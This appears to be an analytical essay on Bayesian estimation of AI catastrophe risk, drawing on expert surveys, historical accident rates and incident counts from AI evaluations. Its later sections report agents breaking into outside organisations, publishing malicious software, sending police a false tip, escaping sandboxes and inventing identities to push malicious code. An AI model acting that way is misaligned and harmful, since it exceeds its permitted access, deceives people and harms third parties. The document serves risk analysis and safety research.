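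Analysts might also ask AI models for estimates. Murray and colleagues explore this because few people are experts on both AI and the specific danger, and they compare the models' answers with those of human experts. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%. If an analyst used that range as the 90% interval of a prior, the prior's shape parameter would be about 5, so one catastrophe would raise its mean by only a fifth.

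The models' agreement is not evidence of precision. Kauk thinks their answers probably echo training data, which include published surveys of experts. Treating the 241 models as 241 more experts would count those surveys repeatedly.

### Averaging people who disagree

*The Economics of p(doom)* describes two opposed camps among AI experts: one sees AI as a controllable tool, the other as an uncontrollable agent. Some of the disagreement may come from what the experts have read. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had limited exposure to the central ideas of AI safety.

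If the camps are far apart, averaging their priors produces a curve with two humps, much like the two-world prior. Suppose half the experts expect 0.01 catastrophes per century and the other half expect one. Each half is fairly confident, with a = 2, so their priors are gamma(2, 20,000) and gamma(2, 200). The average rate is about 0.5% a year, which almost nobody in the first camp would accept.

One catastrophe in three years would raise each camp's estimate by a factor of about 1.5, but it would raise the average of the two from 0.5% to 1.5% a year, a factor of almost three. The average would rise more because the catastrophe would be about a hundred times as likely under the more worried camp's prior, so that camp's weight in the average would go from 50% to 99%.

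A single gamma prior handles this badly. If the analyst uses the average rate and keeps a = 2, the same catastrophe raises the estimate only to 0.75% a year, because the prior does not represent the disagreement between the two camps. Matching both the mean and the standard deviation of the two-humped curve requires a ≈ 0.5 and b ≈ 102 years. That prior gives about the right estimate after the first catastrophe, but it puts 23% of its probability on rates between 0.05% and 0.2% a year, where the two camps together put only 3%. After a second catastrophe in the same three years, it gives 2.4% a year, compared with 2.0% for the two camps.

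It is better to keep a separate prior for each expert, update them all, and give more weight to experts whose priors made the record more probable. After T event-free years, the analyst multiplies each expert's weight by (b/(b + T))ᵃ. Murray and colleagues do something similar at the elicitation stage by fitting a distribution to each expert's answers and drawing random samples across experts. This preserves the separate peaks in expert opinion, because the samples cluster around what the experts believe.

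Answers of 0% or 100% need separate treatment, because no evidence can change a prior of 0%, and 100% by 2100 implies an infinite yearly rate. The analyst can cap such answers, but the choice of cap affects the average. Replacing 100% with 99% gives a rate of 6.2% a year, while 99.9% gives 9.3%.

### Priors from history

Instead of asking experts, the analyst can pick a *reference class*, a set of past cases that AI seems to belong to, and count how often they ended in catastrophe. The analyst can then use the counts directly as the prior's parameters, with the number of events as a and the number of years as b.

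In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, AI researcher Steinhardt estimated how often large disasters occur. He found eleven events since 1500 that each killed at least 1% of the world's population in less than a decade, which implies about a 2% chance of such an event each year. All were wars, famines or epidemics. Among disasters of this size, frequency was roughly inversely proportional to the share of people killed, so he estimated a 0.2% annual chance of an event that kills 10%. Older records are probably incomplete, which would make the true rates higher.

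A rate of 0.2% a year gives a 14% chance of such a disaster by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a similar probability, 15%, for a catastrophe of that size from any cause if AI progresses rapidly. But the reasons behind the two figures are very different. The experts attribute about two-thirds of the risk in that scenario to AI, while Steinhardt notes that no new technology has yet caused a disaster on this scale.

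In reply to the objection that AI makes the present too different from the past for old rates to apply, Steinhardt argues that history helps show which differences matter. The arrival of a new technology is not enough on its own to raise the rate much, but AI also shares features with past causes of catastrophe. It can copy itself, as a pathogen does, and AI systems could coordinate to gain power, as armies do.

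I think the larger problem with a gamma prior is its width. Eleven events in about 520 years give a = 11, so the top of the range of rates is less than three times the bottom. That range reflects only random variation in the historical count, not doubt about whether AI belongs in the same class as wars and plagues. An analyst with such doubts could keep the 2% mean but reduce a to 1 and b to 50 years, which treats five centuries of history as fifty years of evidence about AI.

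In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff compared several reference classes for superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broad abilities exceeding those of humans. His estimates of the chance that such AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The table gives his weighted average for some of the classes over fifty years and converts it to a yearly rate.

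| Reference class | Extinction risk over 50 years | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Species faced with a newly arrived, more capable species | 6.7% | 0.14% |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% | 0.08% |
| Serious incidents with existing AI systems | 0.07% | 0.0014% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | 0.005% | 0.0001% |

The choice of class changes the rate by a factor of about 1,300. Choices within a class also matter. For the first row, Freitas-Groff also calculated a geometric mean, which gives less weight to the highest figures, and got 0.5% instead of 6.7%.

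His estimate for inventions depended on what he counted as one trial. In one calculation he counted each invention separately, and in the other he counted broad categories. No invention has caused human extinction, so he used the beta(½, ½) prior, which gives a mean of 0.5/(n + 1) after n trials without an event. His lowest estimate, 0.6%, corresponds to about 81 trials, and his highest, 6.3%, to about seven.

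Critics call the resulting argument "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps answering with a class that favours its own view. Freitas-Groff finds this objection informative but doesn't think it defeats the approach. He argues that some classes are more plausible than others, and that comparing them shows what someone has to believe to reach a high or low number. In his table, for instance, a high estimate depends heavily on how closely AI resembles a new species. The comparison helps explain disagreements, but the analyst still has to decide how much weight each class deserves.

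Reference classes can also supply only a starting estimate, which is then updated on the track record. Tom Davidson's report on *semi-informative priors*, which Freitas-Groff cites as an example of this kind of forecasting, estimates when AGI will arrive. Davidson uses reference classes to choose the chance of success in the first trial, then updates on the years of AI research without success. An analyst could do the same for catastrophes, as in the earlier adjustment to Laplace's rule. With a first-year chance of 0.2%, taken from Steinhardt's rate, the prior would be close to gamma(1, 500), and three years without a catastrophe would lower its mean only from 0.2% to 0.199%.

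### Counting the same event twice

Experts read the news, so their estimates already reflect what has happened. An analyst who surveys them after an incident, uses their estimates as a prior, and then updates on that incident counts it twice.

Suppose an expert holds a gamma(0.5, 50) prior, with a mean of 1% a year, and a catastrophe happens within a year. The expert updates to gamma(1.5, 51), with a mean of 2.9%. If an analyst then uses the expert's updated view as a prior and counts the same catastrophe and year of exposure again, the result is gamma(2.5, 52), with a mean of 4.8% instead of the correct 2.9%.

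Real cases are less clear, because experts rarely say what changed their minds. In September 2026, Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% within a decade. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported it alongside an attack that summer in which about 700 AI agents at OpenAI hacked into another company. The same week, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano "now sees" a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. The attack may have influenced both men, or they may have held these views already. An analyst who started from their estimates and then raised the rate because of the attack could not tell how much the estimates already reflected it.

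Event-free years can be counted twice in the same way. Respondents to the Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 survey already knew that AI had not killed a tenth of humanity. An analyst who uses their answers as a prior should therefore start counting exposure on 10 June 2026, when the survey closed, and not in 2023. The July attack happened after that date, so the analyst can use it as new evidence to update the prior. For the AI Impacts survey, exposure starts in December 2024, when the researchers answered, although the results came out 21 months later.

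Combining a survey with a reference class can count the same evidence twice, since many experts will have considered the history of wars, pandemics and earlier technologies before answering. Multiplying the two priors as if they were independent would make the analyst too confident.

If the only available experts have already seen the incident, the analyst can ask them how much more likely it was if AI is dangerous than if AI is fairly safe, rather than asking for a new estimate of the risk. Suppose the analyst gave the dangerous case a 10% chance before the incident, and the experts think the incident was three times as likely in that case. The odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, so the probability of the dangerous case becomes 25%.

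## Single accidents in other technologies

Engineers in other fields have seen accidents follow low risk estimates or long clean records. Figures from before and after an accident exist for nuclear power, Concorde and the Space Shuttle. They show how much one accident changed the estimates, and sometimes whether the original estimate was reasonable.

### Core melts before Three Mile Island

The NRC's 1975 Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) estimated how often the core of an American nuclear reactor would melt. Its mean estimate was 9 melts per 100,000 reactor-years, where one reactor-year is one reactor operating for a year. Critics thought this was far too low.

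Operating experience was too limited to show whether the study's estimate was right. By early 1979, American light-water reactors, the usual commercial type, had run for about 310 reactor-years without a core melt. From that record, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 970 melts per 100,000 reactor-years, more than a hundred times the study's estimate.

In *Expert Opinion and Statistical Evidence*, Apostolakis and Mosleh (1979) combined the operating record with the study, which they treated as the opinion of an expert who might be wrong. They based their prior on the record, counting a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant as 0.03 of a core melt, and got a gamma(0.12, 120 reactor-years) distribution. They partly agreed with the critics and judged that the study's most likely value, 1.5 per 100,000, was too low by a factor of ten. The likelihood they chose to express this had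 the same effect as observing one melt in 6,667 reactor-years.

Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gave a gamma(1.12, 6,787) posterior, with a mean of 17 core melts per 100,000 reactor-years and a 95% upper bound of 50. Norman Rasmussen, who had directed the Reactor Safety Study, cited the analysis to Congress in February 1979.

Martz (1979), one of two statisticians who objected, argued in *On the Correct Use of the Bayesian Method for Reactor Core Melt Frequency* that opinion should be the prior and data the likelihood, not the reverse. But swapping them doesn't change the result, because Bayes' rule multiplies the two.

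Easterling (1980), in *Comments on the Bayesian Method for Estimating Reactor Core Melt Frequency*, found a more serious problem. The posterior's most likely value was only 1.8 per 100,000, close to the study's original 1.5, which Apostolakis and Mosleh had just judged ten times too low. This happened because the prior's shape parameter was small. A gamma prior with a = 0.12 contributes a factor of λ^(−0.88), which nearly cancels the factor of λ from the imagined melt. Easterling described this as pooling one core melt with "-0.88(!) core melts".

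In their 1980 *Reply to "Comments on the Bayesian Method for Estimating Reactor Core Melt Frequency"*, Apostolakis and Mosleh conceded that their prior was "strong on the low side" and that they should have shown several posteriors. They compared their result with the critics' version, a gamma(2.03, 6,977) distribution.

| Melts per 100,000 reactor-years | Most likely value | Mean | 95% upper bound |
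|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor Safety Study | 1.5 | 9 | 30 |
| Apostolakis and Mosleh | 1.8 | 17 | 50 |
| Martz and Easterling | 15 | 29 | 68 |

The most likely values differ by a factor of eight, but the means differ by less than a factor of two. The mean matters more for anyone pricing or regulating the risk, so the dispute was less damaging to the estimate than Easterling's criticism suggests.

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Adding this as one event, and ignoring the small amount of extra exposure, raises the mean from 17 to 31 per 100,000 in the original analysis and from 29 to 43 in the critics' version.

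In their 1979 *Reply to "On the Correct Use of the Bayesian Method for Reactor Core Melt Frequency"*, Apostolakis and Mosleh argued against treating the accident as "just another statistical point" and preferred to ask experts for their updated beliefs. They also doubted that counts are objective. For emergency reactor shutdowns, the NRC counted one failure in 7,908 trials, while the industry, in one of its readings of the same experience, counted none in 114,332 tests. The NRC's raw rate is nearly five times the 95% upper bound from that industry count.

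### The practice that followed

Nuclear engineers eventually agreed on a routine for sparse counts. The main reference is the *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Atwood, LaChance and colleagues, 2003), written for the NRC. Atwood had devised the constrained prior described earlier, and Martz was a coauthor. Idaho National Laboratory uses the handbook as the reference for a course on Bayesian estimation, and its *Other Documents* lists the handbook as a source for the methods behind the laboratory's updates of reactor operating data.

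Analysts update an industry-wide prior with one plant's record, as in the earlier example of lost offsite power. They usually do this for events much more common than a core melt, such as pump failures. To estimate the core-melt frequency, a computer repeatedly draws a failure rate for each part from that part's posterior and combines the draws in a logical model of how failures lead to a melt.

This works well for individual parts because many plants have similar pumps, so the prior is based on real counts. But the combined estimate also depends on whether the model includes every important route to an accident, and counting pump failures cannot show that. An AI version would need similar counts for the steps that lead to a catastrophe and a trustworthy model of how those steps combine.

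### Fukushima under four models

Two months after cores melted at Fukushima in March 2011, a French engineer and an economist wrote in a newspaper that a nuclear accident in Europe within thirty years was a certainty. They divided four reactor explosions, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, by 14,000 reactor-years. They then multiplied that rate by thirty years and the number of reactors, which gave 0.49 for France and 1.22 for the European Union. They read these figures as probabilities of about 50% and over 100%.

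Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, reject the method because a probability cannot exceed 1. But the figures make sense as expected numbers of explosions. Under the Poisson model, they imply a 39% chance of at least one explosion in France and a 70% chance in the European Union. These percentages assume that explosions are independent, although the three at Fukushima had a common cause. Counting Fukushima as one event lowers them to 22% and 46%.

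Escobar Rangel and Lévêque counted core melts, whether or not they released radiation. They used a list of ten between 1959 and 2011, counting Fukushima as a single event, and measured exposure by the number of reactors operating each year. They estimated the rate from data up to 2010, then again with 2011 included.

| Model | Melts per 100,000 reactor-years, to 2010 | To 2011 | Increase | Average wait for a melt among 433 reactors, after Fukushima |
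|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, raw count | 62 | 67 | 8% | 3.5 years |
| Constant rate, gamma prior | 41 | 44 | 8% | 5.3 years |
| Steady trend over time | 0.97 | 3.2 | 230% | 72 years |
| Fading memory | 4.4 | 195 | 4,300% | 1.2 years |

If the melt rate is assumed constant, Fukushima changed the estimate little because it was the tenth melt. The gamma prior in the table has a = 1 and b = 10,000 reactor-years, based on a 1990 engineering assessment of five American plants. The first melt would have doubled the mean by raising a from 1 to 2. Nine melts had raised a to 10 before Fukushima, so another could raise the mean by at most 10%, and the extra year of exposure reduced the increase to 8%.

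A prior based on the Reactor Safety Study's upper bound, with a = 1 and b = 3,500, gave almost the same increase, about 7%. By then, the counts mattered much more than the analyst's choice of engineering study.

But the constant rate fits the history badly. Nine of the ten melts happened before 1990, when the world had much less operating experience. If about 400 reactors ran each year from 1990 to 2010, a rate of 62 per 100,000 reactor-years would have produced about five melts. None occurred, and the chance of that at this rate is only 0.6%.

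The trend model lets the rate fall by a fixed percentage each year, which is about 11% in the best fit to all the data. Before Fukushima, two decades without a core melt had pushed the estimate for 2010 below 1 per 100,000. Fukushima more than tripled that estimate because it was evidence against such a steep decline.

The fading-memory model gives older reactor-years less weight than recent ones, so a new accident can outweigh decades of accident-free operation. The estimated accident rate rises 44-fold according to the figures Escobar Rangel and Lévêque report, although they describe the increase as tenfold in their abstract.

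They defend a large increase by arguing that Fukushima exposed weaknesses other plants might share. Evidence of waves over ten metres in the area had emerged in the 1980s, but the operator and a regulator too close to the industry ignored it. That is a good reason to treat the accident as more than one extra count. But a rate of 195 per 100,000 reactor-years seems too high, because it implies 0.84 melts a year among 433 reactors, more than twice the frequency of the 1960s, when the list has four.

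The models therefore rest on different assumptions about which past reactors resemble today's. The constant-rate models give a year of operating an experimental reactor from 1959 as much weight as a year of operating a modern power station, while the fading-memory model gives it almost none. Someone estimating AI risk must also choose how much weight to give the record of older AI models when assessing new ones, and this choice can affect the estimate more than the prior does.

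The estimate also depends on what counts as an accident. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque note that only Chernobyl and Fukushima reached the top level of the international severity scale, while another list has 67 nuclear accidents of various kinds. A broader definition makes the estimate more stable but less informative about the worst accidents.

Such differences also affect comparisons with engineering estimates. In *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents*, Bizet and Lévêque (2016) compare two accident rates for 400 reactors. The rate from past events implies one major accident every 25 years, while the engineering rate implies one every 2,500 years. *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, by the anti-nuclear group WISE International, cites researchers who say statistical studies "almost universally" find that engineering assessments greatly underestimate the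 risk.

The core-melt record supports that criticism less clearly than it first appears to. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque cite an industry estimate of 2 melts per 100,000 reactor-years for American plants, against a historical average of about 69, but the historical figure includes early and experimental reactors. At the industry's rate, 400 reactors running from 1990 to 2011 would have had a 16% chance of at least one melt. One happened, which is mildly surprising but hardly refutes the industry's estimate.

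### Concorde's perfect record

The supersonic airliner Concorde had no fatal accidents in 24 years of service until one crashed near Paris on 25 July 2000, killing 113 people. That week, Phillips (2000) wrote in the *Washington Post* that the crash had turned Concorde from the safest plane on earth into the most dangerous, "statistically speaking".

The perfect record covered far fewer flights than it seemed to. Doyle, Moxon and Kingsley-Jones reported that the whole fleet had made only 76,000 flights, fewer than the world's Boeing 737s made in a week. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2001) lists 661 hull losses (aircraft damaged beyond economic repair) for Western-built commercial jets in 378.6 million departures between 1959 and 2000, or 1.75 per million.

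| Hull losses per million flights | Just before the crash | Just after |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rate | 0 | 13 |
| Mean with a Jeffreys prior | 6.6 | 20 |
| 95% upper bound with a Jeffreys prior | 25 | 51 |
| Mean with a prior based on all jets | 1.4 | 4.1 |

Before its crash, Concorde had completed 76,000 flights without a loss. From that record, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 39 losses per million flights, 23 times the average for all jets. An aircraft type with the average loss rate would have had an 88% chance of the same record. To show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe as the average jet, Concorde would have needed about 1.7 million flights without a loss, which would have taken more than 500 years at the rate it flew.

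The crash did provide some evidence that Concorde was worse than average. Under the Jeffreys prior, the probability that its loss rate was below 1.75 per million fell from 39% to about 3%. However, this prior ignores the records of other jets. The table's last row uses Atwood's constrained prior, with a = 0.5 and its mean set to the all-jet average. One crash still triples the estimate, but only to 4.1 per million, a little over twice the average.

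Boeing puts Concorde's rate at 12.05 losses per million flights, which implies about 83,000 flights for its one loss. Using that total instead lowers the Jeffreys mean after the crash from 20 to 18 per million, so uncertainty about the number of flights matters much less than the choice of prior.

The hull-loss count also left out important warnings. *Accident on 25 July 2000 at La Patte d'Oie in Gonesse* (2002), by the French investigation agency BEA, covers earlier events that damaged Concorde's fuel tanks, including one at Washington in June 1979. Tyrepress' *Concorde "Had History Of Tyre Failures"* says the investigators found 57 burst tyres since 1976, with tank damage on at least six occasions. In 2000 a burst tyre again led to a ruptured tank, and this time the leaking fuel caught fire. An engineer who knew about the earlier damage had reason to worry even while the accident rate was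 zero.

### The Space Shuttle's two estimates

Before the Space Shuttle's first fatal accident, the loss of Challenger in January 1986, NASA's managers and engineers disagreed about the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, reported estimates from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the lower ones from management.

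Challenger broke apart on the programme's 25th flight. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights was 0.025% at the managers' rate and 22% at the engineers' rate. The 24 successful flights before it had barely helped to distinguish between the two rates, because such a run had a 79% chance at the engineers' rate and nearly a 100% chance at the managers'.

How much the managers' estimate should have changed depends on how much they doubted it. Under a gamma prior with a = 1 and a mean of 1 in 100,000, the loss of Challenger only doubles the estimate, to 1 in 50,000. The same calculation with the engineers' mean gives 1 in 62.

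Now suppose a manager had been 99% sure of the 1 in 100,000 figure but had allowed a 1% chance that the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 was right. A run of 25 flights ending in a loss was about 790 times as likely under the engineers' figure, so the manager should have become 89% sure that the engineers were right and estimated the risk at about 1 in 110. Giving the engineers' figure even a 1% chance before the accident would have changed the estimate afterward far more than refining the managers' own figure.

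The shuttle flew 135 times in all and had a second fatal accident, the loss of Columbia in 2003. The probability of two or more losses in 135 flights was 39% at the engineers' rate, but about one in a million at the managers' rate.

As the Space Shuttle programme ended in 2011, NASA retrospectively estimated the risk of disaster at roughly 1 in 10 per flight for the early flights and 1 in 90 for the last ones. At 1 in 10, the first 24 flights had only an 8% chance of all succeeding. But NASA made this estimate knowing about both the Challenger and Columbia accidents, so it can't serve as an independent prior to test against Challenger.

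### Testing a prior with one accident

A first accident is not enough by itself to show that the earlier priors were too narrow. For any prior, the chance of at least one event in exposure T is at most the mean rate multiplied by T. If that limit was very small, the accident is evidence that the mean was too low, and a wider prior with the same mean would not have made the accident less surprising.

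The width of the prior affects how much a first accident raises the estimated chance of a second. Suppose two gamma priors for the shuttle both have the managers' mean of 1 in 100,000, but one has a = 1 and the other has a = 0.01, which expresses far more doubt. Under either prior, the chance of the first loss was 0.025%. After Challenger, the first prior implies a 0.2% chance of another loss in the remaining 110 flights, while the second implies about 10%. The loss of Columbia was therefore much stronger evidence against the narrow prior than against the wide one.

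Later nuclear experience provides a rougher test, with ten melts in about 15,000 reactor-years, or 67 per 100,000. This rate exceeds the 95% upper bounds of both the Reactor Safety Study and Apostolakis and Mosleh, and is almost exactly at the critics' bound. This suggests that the original ranges were too low or too narrow, but again the ten melts include reactors unlike the ones in those studies. Three of the ten happened in America between 1959 and 1966, but none of those three was in a commercial light-water reactor, so they don't contradict the 310 melt-free reactor-years that Apostolakis and Mosleh started from.

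### Famous accidents and changed designs

People write about Concorde and Challenger because they crashed, so these histories make accidents after a clean record look more common than they are. If 30 aircraft types each made 76,000 flights at the average loss rate for all jets, about four types would have at least one loss and the other 26 or so would have none. Someone who studied only the four would find a raw rate of at least 13 losses per million flights, more than seven times the true rate, and might conclude that a clean record is no evidence of safety.

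In Boeing's data, five aircraft types had no hull losses by the end of 2000, including the 777 and the Airbus A330. Some types kept a clean record for a long time. Voronoi's *Accident Rate by Aircraft Type* reports that several common models had no fatal hull losses by 2024, and that two of these, the Boeing 787 and the CRJ-700, had their first in 2025. A fair test of clean records would follow every type that had one on a given date.

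Estimates are subject to the same selection. The managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 became famous because Challenger broke apart, whereas few people remember a low estimate for a machine that never failed. The Challenger case shows that experts can be wrong by a factor of a thousand, but not how often they are. To use such errors to set the width of a prior for AI catastrophe, an analyst would need a list of past estimates compiled without knowledge of how they turned out.

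Engineers also change designs after accidents, so the records before and after an accident cover different machines. NASA redesigned the shuttle's booster joints after Challenger. The shuttle had one loss in its first 25 flights and one in the next 110, so the raw rate fell from 4% to 0.9%. NASA had good engineering reasons to think that the later flights were safer, but two accidents were too few to confirm it. Even if all 135 flights had been equally risky, there would have been a 34% chance that at least one of the two losses fell in the first 25.

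## Counts from AI evaluation runs

AI companies test their models hundreds of thousands of times, far more than the 135 flights the Space Shuttle made in total. In 2026, some of those tests led to real break-ins at outside organisations, though none came close to a catastrophe. One developer published both the number of break-ins and the number of runs it had searched, so an analyst can calculate a rate. The rate for the same events can differ by a factor of thousands, depending on what the analyst divides by.

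### Three incidents, then four

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched the cybersecurity evaluations of its own Claude models for similar events. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems.

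Anthropic grouped the six runs into three incidents. In four runs of one evaluation, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company, which shared a name with the exercise's fictional target. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and used one system's leaked credentials to get into a security company's database. In the sixth run, an unreleased research model broke into a third organisation. Every model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

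In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, a single run from January that involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The July search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

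The table gives the rate for each choice of exposure, using the Jeffreys prior.

| Incidents and exposure | Mean per 100 million | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 141,006 runs | 2,500 | 600 to 5,700 |
| 4 in 141,006 runs | 3,200 | 960 to 6,700 |
| 4 in 9.2 million flagged transcripts | 49 | 15 to 100 |
| 4 in 481 million transcripts | 0.9 | 0.3 to 2.0 |

The rate in the top row is 2.5 incidents per 100,000 runs. Replacing the Jeffreys prior with a flat one raises that to 2.8, and the 1/λ prior lowers it to 2.1. With the incident count held at four, replacing 141,006 runs with 481 million transcripts divides the rate by 3,400. Over a billion future runs, the expected number of incidents would be about 25,000 at the top row's rate and about nine at the bottom row's.

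### What belongs in the denominator

The 141,006 runs were cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude might have reached the internet. At their incident rate, another 100,000 runs of the same kind, with the same suppliers and the same mistakes, would produce two or three incidents on average.

The 481 million transcripts include training exercises, evaluations unrelated to hacking, and the logs of subagents, which are helper copies that a model starts for part of a task. Many of these could not have led to a break-in because the model had no connection to the outside world. Including them is like counting the hours aircraft spend parked as flying hours. One run can also produce several transcripts, so the total isn't a count of runs. The resulting rate shows that break-ins this serious were a tiny part of the model activity that Anthropic searched, which may matter to a regulator, but it hardly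 helps to forecast what a model will do once it is online.

The 9.2 million flagged transcripts are closer to the right group, but a transcript can contain a web address even if the model never connected to anything.

Runs also vary in length. The runs in the four incidents each involved between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model directed about 1,800 actions at its intended target before it found the real company. If the evaluators had stopped it after 1,000 actions, they would have recorded no incident. A count of runs gives a ten-minute exercise the same weight as a 34-hour one, so hours or actions would be a better measure of exposure.

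The fourth incident has a modest effect at most on the estimated rate. Anthropic's wording does not make clear whether the missed runs were among the original 141,006. If they were, the mean rises from 2.5 to 3.2 per 100,000. If they were not, the number of runs also rises, and an extra 40,000 would leave the mean at 2.5. Both figures are well inside the original interval, but this is partly luck, because the interval accounts only for chance variation in the number of incidents, not for incidents the search missed.

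The count also depends on how serious an event has to be. The September search found no other cases "of similar or worse severity", but in October Anthropic disclosed a series of milder ones. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, describes models that exploited basic software flaws and submitted forms they should not have. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. It sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Some of the milder events happened in ordinary internal use, not in evaluations. The count of four covers only the most severe events, so an analyst who includes the milder ones needs a new count and a new denominator.

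### How often a model misbehaves once the fault is there

Anthropic also rebuilt the situation behind the incidents as a simulation in which the model could solve the task only by going outside the permitted targets. It counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs.

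These percentages are tens of thousands of times higher than 2.5 per 100,000, but they don't contradict it. They are conditional on the model already facing a faulty task, and almost no runs in the historical record ended in a break-in partly because few runs put a model in that position. The two kinds of rate are related by

P(harmful action in a run) = P(the run has the fault) × P(harmful action, given the fault)

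If one run in 10,000 had such a fault, Mythos 5 would act harmfully in 8.2 runs per 100,000 and Mythos 5.1 in 3.3. If the evaluators repaired nine-tenths of the faulty environments, Mythos 5's rate would fall to 0.8 per 100,000, well below Mythos 5.1's rate without the repairs.

With 150 runs, the 95% interval for Mythos 5 is about 75% to 87%, which accounts only for sampling error. Anthropic warns that the true figure would probably be lower in a fixed environment, because the automated auditor running the simulation actively tries to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model's written reasoning also treated something about the situation as fake, which was correct because the situation was simulated.

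The figure also changes with the details of the scenario. In one set of simulated tasks, a model could succeed only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox (the sealed-off environment where it runs). Mythos 5 tried to do this in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. None of the eight production models that Anthropic tested attacked a simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic deliberately trained to cheat on tasks did so 38% of the time. Mythos 5.1's rate is therefore 33% in one scenario and zero in two others, and nobody knows how often real tasks resemble each of them.

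Repeated runs can also correct an impression from a single one. In July, Anthropic was somewhat reassured that the research model had stopped its attack after recognising that its target was real. In September, Anthropic replayed the run many times from the same point, and the model stopped in only about 5.5% of the replays, so the original outcome was unusual.

### When several runs share one cause

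The four Opus 4.7 runs were not independent trials, because they used the same model and the same task, and the fictional target shared its name with the same real company each time. During the attack, the model also found user accounts that Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left behind.

The table shows how much the estimate changes if the analyst groups related runs. It uses the July figures, with 141,006 runs as the exposure throughout.

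| What counts as one event | Events | Mean per 100,000 runs | 95% interval | Top of interval ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A run with unauthorised access | 6 | 4.6 | 1.8 to 8.8 | 5 |
| An incident | 3 | 2.5 | 0.6 to 5.7 | 9 |
| A supplier whose environments produced incidents | 1 | 1.1 | 0.08 to 3.3 | 43 |

The interval for runs is the narrowest, but it is too narrow, since it treats four versions of one event as four separate pieces of evidence. An analyst who needs a rate per run can allow for this. Suppose incidents occur independently, and each can affect several runs. The variance of the number of affected runs is then roughly the sum of the squared group sizes:

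4² + 1² + 1² = 18

The standard error is √18, or 4.2 runs. If all six runs were independent, the variance would be 6 and the standard error would be √6, or 2.4 runs. An error of 4.2 on a count of 6 is 71%, the same relative error as on a count of two independent events. The effective number of events is the square of the total number of runs divided by the sum of the squared run counts for each incident, here 36/18 = 2. Adding the fourth incident raises it to 49/19, or about 2.6.

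Even this assumes that the incidents were independent. But all of them happened in environments from the same outside partner, which SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* identifies as Irregular. The early Opus 4.6 and the research model also got online by the same route. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the episode as a problem in the supply of evaluations rather than as four independent model failures.

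On that view there has been one event, and the relevant exposure is the number of suppliers, or of separately built environments, rather than the 141,006 runs. If Anthropic had used ten suppliers (an invented figure), the Jeffreys prior would give a 14% chance that a new supplier's environments have a fault like this, with a 95% interval from 1% to 38%. Checking ten more suppliers would narrow that range considerably, but another 100,000 runs in the existing environments would barely change it.

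Pooling different environments can also produce an average that doesn't match any of them. Suppose 1% of the 141,006 runs used the partner's environments. The incident rate there would be about 250 per 100,000. The other 139,596 runs would have no incidents, so the rule of three would put their rate below 2.1 per 100,000. Anthropic has some evidence that its environments differ. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company found no case of a model breaking out to reach forbidden outside resources when evaluations ran inside its own sandbox tooling. The company did find configuration errors that models used, but none led to a compromise of outside systems.

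Someone forecasting next year's incidents would therefore learn more from a list of environments, with the number of runs in each, than from millions of extra transcripts.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, got worse results in far fewer runs. In July 2026 it did 122 runs of seven models on two simulated computer networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

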